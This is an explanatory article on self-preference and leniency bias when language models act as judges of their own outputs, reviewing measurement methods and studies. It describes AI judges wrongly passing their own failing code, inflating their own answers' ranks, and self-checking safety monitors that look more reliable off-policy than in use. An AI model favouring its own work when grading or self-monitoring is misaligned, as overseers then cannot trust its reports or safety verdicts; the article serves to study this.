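# Self-preference and leniency bias when language models grade their own outputs

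## How language models come to grade their own outputs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly grade text as well as write it. Developers give a model an essay, some code or a proposed action and ask whether it is good, which of two versions is better, or whether it is safe to release. The model that grades is called the judge, and the model that produced the material is called the generator. Often the same model does both. Since 2023 researchers have reported that judges tend to rate their own outputs above those of other models and people, whether or not the outputs deserve it. Researchers call this tendency self-preference, but they disagree about how much of what they have measured is bias.

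Grading by model spread because human graders are slow and expensive, and no simple program can mark an open-ended answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with human votes on chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Three years later, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) described grading by model as standard practice.

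### Three forms of verdict

In a pairwise comparison, the judge model is given a question and two answers, and it picks the better one or declares a tie. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks for three examples of how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. One answer repeats a point about the money supply three times, while the other covers interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 picked the second. The order of the answers can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4's verdict was consistent in only 65 percent of cases, so they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

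In direct scoring, the judge rates one answer on its own. A judging prompt in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) uses a scale from 1 to 10 and reserves 1 and 2 for answers that are irrelevant, contain substantial factual errors or generate harmful content. A fluent answer that gets the central fact wrong should therefore score at most 2, as should a well-written answer that helps someone do harm, so a low score does not show whether the problem was quality or safety.

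A yes/no rubric breaks the verdict into separate criteria, and the judge marks each one as met or not met. For example, if a prompt in IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, asks for a reply without commas, one criterion is "no commas". A program can check that criterion too, so researchers can count a judge's mistakes exactly. Other rubrics leave more to opinion. HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chatbots, has 48,562 distinct criteria, some about matters such as tone. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference on IFEval was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in the other two formats. They suggest that a judge may identify its own answer more easily when a rival's answer is beside it.

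### Where judge and generator coincide

Benchmarks are the most visible case, because a developer's model may grade a benchmark on which it is also scored. Arena-Hard, introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as its default judge. The paper reports that this judge ranked GPT models slightly higher than human preference did, and Claude models lower. Newer models show similar gaps. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 overestimated its own performance by about 4 points relative to the majority vote of a panel of judges, which is itself only a proxy for the truth. A gap of that size could change the order of closely matched models.

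Developers also increasingly use a language model as a judge, with a rubric, to assign rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn high rewards. If the judge is the model being trained, or a closely related one, this can create a feedback loop in which training moves the outputs toward whatever the judge already favours. Scores can then rise without the outputs improving.

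Language models also grade their own outputs while a system is in use. A coding agent, a program in which a language model edits and runs software with little supervision, may write a patch, rate it, and revise it if the rating is poor. The same model may then review the pull request, the formal proposal to merge the patch into the main code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives two more examples, both directly relevant to safety. An assistant that operates tools may judge whether its next step is too risky, and a safety filter may have the model check its own reply before the user sees it.

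Anthropic, the developer of Claude, relies heavily on self-review for its coding agent Claude Code. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a software developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), reports that Claude writes about 90 percent of Claude Code's own code. Claude agents then look for bugs in each change, and other Claude agents vote on what they find. Changes also go through automated tests before release, and the share of merged changes that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40 percent between June and September 2026. In the blogger's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. Claude missed many bugs, but this does not show that it missed them because it had written the code. Another Claude review might have caught some of them, and a fair test would also need Claude's reviews of code by other authors.

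Self-grading also appears in published statistics. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, presents an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction under human oversight. The headline result was that Claude led 26 percent of the work, as Campbell (2026) reported on the day of release in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

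IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude judge assigned the levels. The judge was separate but not independent, because an independent judge neither generated the text nor belongs to the generator's model family. If the judge overrated Claude's part in the work, the 26 percent figure would be too high, but the figure alone doesn't show whether this happened.

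Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and plans to give outside evaluators access to monitor such metrics. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since examined the related question of how much AI speeds up research at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusions but little of the support for them, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

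### Deserved preference, leniency and self-specific leniency

A judge that scores its own answer above another model's may be right, since stronger models tend to write better answers and an accurate judge should score those higher. A judge may also be lenient, giving more favourable or safer verdicts than the material warrants, whoever wrote it. Self-specific leniency is how much more lenient a judge is toward its own output than toward comparable output by others.

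The table gives invented scores out of 10. The "deserved" scores come from a trusted reference, such as a human expert or a set of software tests, and the "given" scores come from the judge.

| Pattern | Own answer, deserved | Own answer, given | Other's answer, deserved | Other's answer, given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct preference | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Leniency toward everyone | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
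| Self-specific leniency | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| General and self-specific leniency together | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

Suppose a judge compares its own answer with a better one. With general leniency, it adds 2 points to both answers and still ranks them correctly. With self-specific leniency, it adds 3 points to its own answer and none to the other, which is enough to rank the worse answer first. With both biases, it adds 3 points to its own answer and 1 to the other. General leniency then accounts for 1 of the 3 points, and self-specific leniency for the other 2.

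A judge that gives its own output an 8 and another model's output a 6 may be correctly preferring the better output, or it may be lenient only toward itself. Telling these apart requires knowing the scores the outputs deserve, and people usually turn to a judge because they don't have those scores. Where a reference does exist, researchers can isolate unearned self-preference, in which the judge favors its own output even though that output is wrong or worse. Some papers call this "harmful" or "illegitimate" self-preference.

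General leniency is easy to find when a model grades answers it did not write. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade two other models' answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when it also had a reference solution.

The wording of the task can also produce leniency. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to judge a reply that encouraged a parent to try melatonin on a ten-year-old for a few weeks. The model found a violation when asked only about the rule against regulated advice, but none when asked about the whole rulebook, which included that rule. The reply was the same both times, so its authorship cannot explain the change.

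Zheng and colleagues also introduced the term "self-enhancement bias" for judges that favour their own answers, borrowing it from research on social cognition. They compared six models' win rates under each judge with the same models' win rates under human voters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percent higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 percent higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data were too limited, and the differences too small, to establish whether the bias existed.

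Newer models have replaced all three judges, so the percentages are out of date. However, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that recent judges that handle images as well as text still tend to give their own outputs higher average scores. These averages don't show how much of the difference is due to the outputs being better.

Zheng and colleagues also explained why a controlled test is hard. Nobody can easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality as well. A judge might therefore be responding to familiar wording, and researchers measure familiarity with perplexity. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes perplexity as a measure of how well a model predicts the next token on average, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For a text of $N$ tokens,

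$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2; if every token had a probability of one twentieth, it is 20. OpenAI keeps the text fixed and compares models. Research on judges more often keeps the model fixed and compares texts, and there low perplexity means familiar text. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, which tends to choose tokens that it finds probable.

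### Why the error costs more in safety

An inflated quality score distorts a ranking, which someone can correct later. A safety verdict often determines whether a reply is sent to the user or a command is run, and the result can be irreversible. After one wrong "safe" verdict, an agent could email a confidential document to an outsider, and nobody could recall it. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to Anthropic, a decision to launch a model can also depend on the quality of its safety tests, and that the company recommends validating AI graders against human experts.

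Two rates describe how such a gate performs. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the judge passes as safe, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags as harmful. Suppose a judge screens 1,000 replies, of which 20 are harmful. If it passes 5 of the harmful replies and flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones, its miss rate is 25 percent, its false alarm rate is 5 percent, and its accuracy is 94.6 percent. A judge that called every reply safe would be 98 percent accurate but would catch none of the harmful replies. Leniency raises the miss rate and lowers the false alarm rate, so a lenient judge can look like an improvement to anyone who watches only accuracy or complaints about needless blocking.

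Anthropic's monitoring system checks the actions of its internal agents before they run, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to IT之家. Calculating the system's miss rate would also require knowing how many harmful actions got through.

Developers usually estimate the miss rate off-policy, on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. Grading is on-policy when an agent checks a patch or reply it has just generated. Khullar and colleagues warn that off-policy tests can make a self-checking model look more reliable than it is in use. They attribute this to self-attribution bias, in which a judge rates the same action more favourably when the prompt format presents it as the judge's own. Much current practice falls between off-policy and on-policy grading. In Claude Code's review process, for example, a Claude subagent reads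 the change in a fresh context, so the judge shares the generator's weights but has no record of having written the code.

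## Telling bias apart from a better answer

The simplest measure of self-preference is the self-win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer. A judge that picks its own answer 70 percent of the time may be biased, or its answer may be better that often. Later measures rule out this second explanation, along with the possibilities that the judge is lenient toward all answers or that the question is too hard for it to judge.

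### What the self-win rate mixes together

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the self-win rate into parts. They start from $s_J$, the probability that judge $J$ votes for its own answer over a rival's, and use three averages:

- $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better, according to a trusted reference.
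- $\mathrm{LSP}$, or legitimate self-preference, is the average of $s_J$ over those comparisons.
- $\mathrm{ILSP}$, or illegitimate self-preference, is the average of $s_J$ over the comparisons in which the judge's own answer is worse. It measures unearned self-preference.

The self-win rate is

$$\mathrm{SP} = \mathrm{Acc}\cdot\mathrm{LSP} + (1-\mathrm{Acc})\cdot\mathrm{ILSP},$$

and the bias is the difference between this rate and the rate the judge deserves:

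$$\mathrm{Bias} = \mathrm{SP}-\mathrm{Acc} = (1-\mathrm{Acc})\cdot\mathrm{ILSP} - \mathrm{Acc}\cdot(1-\mathrm{LSP}).$$

The term containing ILSP measures the credit the judge gives its own answers when they are worse, while the term containing LSP measures the credit it fails to give them when they are better.

Suppose a judge writes the better answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, so Acc is 0.6. It picks its own answer in 54 of those 60 (LSP = 0.9) and in 16 of the other 40 (ILSP = 0.4), so its self-win rate is 0.70. It wrongly picks its own answer in 16 comparisons and wrongly rejects it in 6, so its bias is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

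Now suppose the same judge writes the better answer in 80 of 100 comparisons, while LSP and ILSP stay the same. Its self-win rate rises to 0.80, but its bias falls to zero, because 8 undeserved wins cancel 8 missed ones. The judge still picks its own answer in 40 percent of the cases where that answer is worse. A bias of zero therefore doesn't show that a judge is fair, and several later studies focus on ILSP or a similar measure.

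ILSP can register bias in a judge that has no self-preference. A judge that tossed a coin would have an ILSP of 0.5, whoever wrote the answers. If that judge wrote the better answer only 20 percent of the time, its measured bias would be 0.30. To show self-preference, researchers need to know how the same judge treats bad answers by other models.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Separating bias from a real difference in quality requires a reference, and some tasks supply one. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. If it picked a winner in one order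 and declared a tie in the other, the winner stood, and if it picked a different winner in each order, the result was a tie.

Chen and colleagues then looked at the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct. Their harmful self-preference propensity, averaged over the set $\mathcal{S}$ of seven rivals, is

$$\mathrm{HSPP}_J=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{G\in\mathcal{S}}\frac{\text{questions where } J \text{ is wrong, } G \text{ is right and } J \text{ picks itself}}{\text{questions where } J \text{ is wrong and } G \text{ is right}}.$$

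This is ILSP with final verdicts in place of probabilities. A companion measure, the legitimate self-preference ratio, starts from the judge's votes for itself:

$$\mathrm{LSPR}_J=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{G\in\mathcal{S}}\frac{\text{questions where } J \text{ is right, } G \text{ is wrong and } J \text{ picks itself}}{\text{questions where exactly one is right and } J \text{ picks itself}}.$$

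Models that solved more problems picked their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 across the three datasets. They were also more accurate judges. On MATH500, when the strongest Qwen and Llama judges picked their own answers in these comparisons, those answers were correct more than 95 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models' preference for their own answers is mostly justified.

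That conclusion needs some care because the LSPR depends heavily on how often the judge's own answer is correct. A judge that always voted for itself and had the correct answer in 95 of 100 comparisons would have an LSPR of 95 percent without evaluating any of the answers.

The same models look worse on the HSPP, which measures how often a model picks its own answer when that answer is wrong and its rival's is right. Qwen2.5-72B did so 86 percent of the time on MATH500 and 73 percent on MMLU, compared with overall self-win rates of 55 and 52 percent. Stronger models tended to have a higher HSPP, although the trend was weaker for code. Chen and colleagues see this as overconfidence and a possible safety problem.

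Question difficulty is another possible explanation. A strong model gets few questions wrong, and those are likely to be hard ones. On a hard question, it might prefer a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it, and HSPP includes no comparison that would reveal this.

### Open-ended answers

For open-ended answers, such as summaries or advice, researchers have to take the reference from other judges.

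The DBG score, named after "debiased gold" judges, does this with a panel. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and Roytburg and colleagues reproduced it for instruction following, truthfulness and translation. Their panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the majority vote decided which answer was better. The score is the bias formula with the panel's verdicts in place of the truth:

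$$\mathrm{DBG}_J = \mathrm{SP}_J - \text{share of comparisons in which the panel prefers } J\text{'s answer}.$$

If the judge picks its own answer in 63 of 100 comparisons and the panel picks that answer in 55, the score is 0.08. The panel's mistakes affect this score. If human experts would also have chosen the judge's answer 63 times, the 0.08 reflects the panel's error rather than bias in the judge. Agreement between pairs of panel members ranged from 0.60 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

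Regression uses third-party scores in a more flexible way. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Play Favorites*. A simple version of such a regression is

$$\text{score}_J(y) = a_J + b\,q(y) + c\,\mathrm{own}_J(y) + \text{error},$$

where $q(y)$ is the third party's score for answer $y$, and $\mathrm{own}_J(y)$ is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 if it did not. The constant $a_J$ absorbs the judge's leniency toward everyone, and $c$ is the extra credit for its own work. If a judge gives its own answers an 8 and gives a 7 to other models' answers of the same quality, $c$ is 1.

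Roytburg and colleagues object that the method used in *Play Favorites* doesn't separate deserved from undeserved self-preference. An extra point for a model's own answer doesn't change the verdict if that answer would have won anyway, but it reverses the verdict if the other answer was slightly better.

### Leniency toward everyone

With yes/no criteria, researchers can measure a judge's leniency toward each generator separately. Pombal and colleagues define the overestimation rate of judge $J$ toward generator $G$ as

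$$O(J,G)=\frac{\text{criteria that } G\text{'s outputs fail but } J \text{ marks as met}}{\text{criteria that } G\text{'s outputs fail}}.$$

They then divide the judge's rate for its own outputs by its average rate for a set $\mathcal{S}_J$ of generators outside its model family:

$$\text{HSPP ratio}(J)=\frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_J|}\sum_{G\in\mathcal{S}_J}O(J,G)}.$$

A judge that passes 60 percent of every model's failed outputs, including its own, has a ratio of 1, so general leniency cancels out. A second version of the ratio uses the average pass rate for related models, such as smaller models of the same family, as the numerator.

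On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but Pombal and colleagues found a statistically significant effect for only two. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but its 95 percent interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53 because its outputs failed only 32 criteria, 7 of which it wrongly passed.

The effects were much larger on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. Pombal and colleagues used 177 problems with 5,685 hidden tests and asked each judge whether a program would pass each test. GPT-5's ratio was 20, although 97 percent of its verdicts were correct. Both can be true because a ratio can be large even when the absolute rates are small.

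| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 36.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 16.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 13.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 15.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −1.3 |

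GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of them. Those errors are about 0.2 percent of its roughly 68,000 verdicts, so they barely affect its accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the same share of its own failures, but its ratio is only 1.71 because it was far more lenient toward other models than GPT-5 was. GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it judged other models' code so well.

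The ratio is also a poor guide to how safe it is to let a model check its own code. Llama 4 Maverick has a modest ratio of 1.34, yet it marked more than three quarters of its own failures as passes. The first column of percentages is enough for choosing a model to check its own work, but studying self-preference requires both columns.

GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot than those of weaker models. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all twelve judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in most groups, but it was zero for the programs that were easiest to judge, where GPT-5 passed none of its own failures. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was less steady, at 1.1 in one group and above 7 in others.

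A stricter check used only the tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. The ratio was then 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. Difficulty therefore accounts for part of the original ratio of 20, but a large effect remains.

The size of that effect is uncertain. Each check used between 209 and 247 failed tests, and the interval for the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs from 3.1 to 12.8. The intervals treat every test as independent, even though one program can have many tests. If GPT-5 misread a few of its programs, those mistakes could account for many of the 128 errors.

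### Pairs of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, a judge has no reason to prefer its own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this idea to measure self-preference in 20 models. Each model answered 100 everyday prompts, such as a request for an easy way to clean a showerhead. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

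Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones by other models, in both orders. Let $\rho$ be the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times. For the baseline $\rho^{\text{null}}$, the model judged equal pairs by two other models, and Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose a designated answer both times. The bias is

$$\beta = \rho - \rho^{\text{null}}.$$

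Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest positive bias, at 0.307 (0.741 − 0.434). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest negative bias, at −0.229 (0.193 − 0.422), so it tended to prefer the other answer. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias close to zero.

These results depend on whether the pairs really are equal in quality. The two scoring models' ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.658, and their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin that defines equality. If a judge detected a real difference in quality that the scoring models had missed, it would look biased.

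Yang and colleagues checked the automated labels against the judgments of three human experts, who grouped 1,000 answers by quality. The two agreed on 79.8 percent of pairs. This is a respectable result because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, but the labels still differed from the experts' judgments on about one pair in five.

The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues intend. It is meant to cancel general tastes, such as a liking for long answers. But their definition includes each pair of outside answers twice, with each answer taking a turn as the designated one, so a liking for long answers raises the count in one direction and lowers it in the other, and the two effects cancel. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat's baseline of 0.434 means the model was consistent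 on about 87 percent of those pairs. If a judge likes long answers and also writes them, $\beta$ will count that taste as self-preference.

The breakdown by type of task is unreliable. On text generation, one table gives Qwen3-235B-Thinking a bias of 0.86, while another gives it 0.336.

### Another model's wrong answer to the same question

Roytburg and colleagues address the problem of hard questions. Suppose a judge answered B to a multiple-choice question and the correct answer was C. The usual experiment tests whether the judge prefers its own B to a rival's C. Roytburg and colleagues repeat the comparison with the same question and rival answer, but replace the judge's wrong answer with one from another model, which they call a proxy. If the judge votes for its own wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the proxy's 45 percent of the time, only the extra 15 points can come from self-preference.

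In symbols, let $p_{\text{own}}(x)$ be the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer to question $x$, and $p_{\text{proxy}}(x)$ the probability that it votes for the proxy's, each time against the same rival answer. The difference is

$$\Delta(x) = p_{\text{own}}(x) - p_{\text{proxy}}(x).$$

When several models had failed the same question, Roytburg and colleagues averaged the judge's votes over those models. They then averaged $\Delta(x)$ over the questions the judge had got wrong and used a paired t-test to check whether the mean was above zero. For open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that a panel or a stronger model preferred the rival's answer.

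They applied this test to four earlier experiments, covering 16 models and 9 datasets. The table shows some of the results. The middle column is the rate for proxies, inferred from the other two columns.

| Judge and dataset | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for proxies' worse answers | Excess for its own, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
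| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MBPP+ | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval (instruction following) | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Qwen2.5-7B often chose its own wrong answers on QuALITY, but in the control it chose other models' wrong answers even more often. It was a poor judge of those questions, but it wasn't favouring itself. Gemma-2-9B also chose some bad answers by other models, but it chose its own bad answers about twice as often. The excess in the last column is self-specific leniency, while the rate for proxies combines general leniency with inability to judge.

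The control also changes which models look most biased. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest raw self-preference rates of the 11 judges but the largest excess after the control. More of the measured self-preference tended to remain in larger models than in smaller ones, so the trend that Chen and colleagues reported still holds, but more weakly.

The headline figure in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* is 89.6 percent, but descriptions of it differ. The abstract connects it with "total self-preference probability mass". The introduction presents it as the average share of measured self-preference that evaluator uncertainty accounts for. The lay summary on the conference website treats it as the share of reported instances that show no sign of true self-preference.

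The results table supports the introduction. Each of its 54 rows covers one judge on one dataset and gives the percentage by which the measured rate fell after the control. The unweighted average fall is 89.55 percent across the 50 rows outside the two news-summary datasets. About half of the 54 rows still show a statistically significant excess, so the average doesn't mean that nine in ten judges are unbiased.

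This kind of average also gives extra weight to rows that end below zero. Llama-3.2-3B's rate on MMLU went from 18.7 to −12.6, a fall of 167 percent. Capping each row's fall at 100 percent would lower the average from 89.6 to about 85 percent. The broad conclusion would stay the same, but the method isn't precise enough to justify the decimal place. The paper's text and table also give different figures for some judges. Llama-3.1-8B's rate on AlpacaEval, for example, falls from 49 to 3.2 percent in the text and from 39.1 to 6.8 percent in the table.

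### How well the proxies match

The control works only if the proxy's answer is about as bad as the judge's own, and losing to the same rival doesn't guarantee that. The proxies for GPT-4's news summaries were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all much newer models. If they wrote better summaries than GPT-4, then GPT-4 was right to vote for them more often, and its excess of −17.8 would hide any self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between judges' win rates and those of their proxies, which suggests a good match on average but doesn't show whether the match is good in a particular case.

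A judge that answered B would probably still pick B when it grades. It may vote for its own answer because of that conclusion, and a proxy that answered D would not get the same benefit. Roytburg and colleagues therefore ran a version with only proxies that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. In another version, they used only the two proxies closest to the judge in overall accuracy.

They consider the results consistent with the main analysis, but the measured excess changes noticeably with the choice of proxy. Across the three datasets with checkable answers, Qwen2.5-72B's average excess was 12.8 points with all proxies and 7.9 points in each of the stricter versions. Llama-3.3-70B's was 4.4 points with all proxies, 13.5 with the same wrong answer, and 2.1 with the closest accuracy. Agreement with the conclusion can't explain the whole excess for either model.

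A further argument in the paper is weaker. Roytburg and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each vote with binary entropy,

$$H_2(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is highest when $p$ is one half. Judges were about as uncertain when their own answer was present as when a proxy's was, and the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.85. The paper takes this as a sign that self-preference doesn't drive the uncertainty. However, entropy is the same for $p$ and $1-p$. A judge that gave its own answer a 70 percent chance and a proxy's answer a 30 percent chance would have an entropy of 0.88 in both cases, despite a strong preference for itself.

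The control also matters when researchers test remedies. Chen and colleagues found that judges had a lower HSPP when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues, who used proxies as a control, found no consistent benefit. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-14B's excess rose from −2.8 points to 18.4 points when it wrote out its reasoning. Written reasoning may have made the judges better at the task without reducing their bias toward their own answers.

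### Where the measures agree and disagree

The ratio from Pombal and colleagues and the excess from Roytburg and colleagues look very different, but both compare a judge's errors on its own work with its errors on other work. If a judge passes its own failures $r$ times as often as other models' failures, the self-specific share of its errors on its own work is

$$1-\frac{1}{r}.$$

On IFEval, the median ratio across the twelve judges is about 1.07, which gives a self-specific share of about 7 percent. This is close to the average of roughly 10 percent that remained after the proxy control. Two separate methods therefore suggest that most of a typical judge's apparent self-preference is general error.

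GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench is a large exception. Its ratio of 20 gives a self-specific share of 95 percent, and even the lowest ratio from tests that another model had also failed gives 82 percent. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test any judges from GPT-5's generation, so their average can't rule out strong self-preference in newer models. But one model's result on one coding benchmark doesn't show that self-preference is generally stronger in newer models.

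The same model can also look biased on one measure and not on another. Gemma 3 12B had a clear positive bias of 0.181 on the equal-quality pairs used by Yang and colleagues, but Pombal and colleagues measured ratios of only 1.03 on IFEval and 0.97 on LiveCodeBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative bias of 20 models on the equal-quality pairs but a ratio of 1.78 on code.

The two studies differ as much in their tasks as in their measures. In one, judges chose the better of two everyday answers, and in the other, they predicted whether a program would pass a test. A judge could easily favour its own output in one setting and not in the other, so a claim that a model has self-preference needs to specify the task and the form of verdict.

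### One answer and eight judges

All of these methods compare how a judge treats different answers, so they need some way to match the answers' quality. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoid this by comparing how different judges treat the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical information service. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, without labels showing which model had written each one.

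For each answer, let $r_{\text{author}}$ be the rank that the model that wrote it gives it, where 1 is best, and let $\bar{r}_{\text{outside}}$ be the average rank from the other seven judges. The study's main measure, called Answer Rank Bias, is

$$D=\bar{r}_{\text{outside}}-r_{\text{author}}.$$

If the outside judges place an answer fourth on average and its author places it second, the bias is 2.

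Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 positions. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94. It placed its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the outside judges placed them at about 4.7. Qwen 3.8 27B had the smallest bias, at 0.32. The average was almost the same, at 1.26, when the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without grading criteria. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

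Ansari and colleagues also calculated each judge's win rate for its own answers, and the results again show that this number can be a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 percent of its competitors, but the outside judges also ranked Opus highest overall. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8 percent of comparisons, yet it ranked its answers slightly higher than the other judges did.

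However, rank bias is limited when a model's answers already rank near the top. The outside judges placed Opus's answers at about 2.0 on average, and Opus could rank them no higher than first, so its bias could not be much more than 1. It was 0.97, nearly the maximum. Rankings alone cannot show whether Opus would have favoured its answers more strongly if they had been worse.

Raw scores can even point in the opposite direction. The Answer Score Bias is the author's score for an answer minus the average score from the outside judges, on a scale from 0 to 5:

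$$B=\text{score}_{\text{author}}-\overline{\text{score}}_{\text{outside}}.$$

GPT-5.6 Terra had a score bias of −0.75 but ranked its own answers above 93.7 percent of competitors. This can happen when a strict judge gives its own answer a low score and the other answers even lower ones. Comparing ranks instead of scores removes differences in strictness between judges.

Using ranks also slightly inflates the measured bias. When an outside judge moves its own answer up, it pushes other answers down, which makes the models that wrote them look more biased. If every judge moved its own answer up by 1.07 positions and was otherwise fair, the measured average would be 1.22.

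The larger uncertainty is whether the model or the other judges are right. A model may apply its own standard of good medical advice both when it writes answers and when it ranks them. It would then favour its own answers because they meet that standard, and its ranking might even be correct. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so their study shows that models rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but not how much of that preference is unjustified.

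Ansari and colleagues also tested whether the judges were responding to names. For 200 of the questions, all eight judges ranked the answers again with each author's name attached. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, a change of −0.094 with a 95 percent interval from −0.148 to −0.040. Claude Opus 5 was the only judge whose individual bias changed significantly. Naming the authors did not strengthen the preference, and almost all of it was already present when the judges saw only the text.

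## Self-recognition and familiar text as causes

Some self-preference remains after researchers account for quality and for judges' uncertainty on hard questions, and it has two main explanations. The self-recognition explanation is that a judge identifies a text as its own and favours it for that reason. The familiarity explanation is that a judge favours any text it can easily predict, which usually includes its own.

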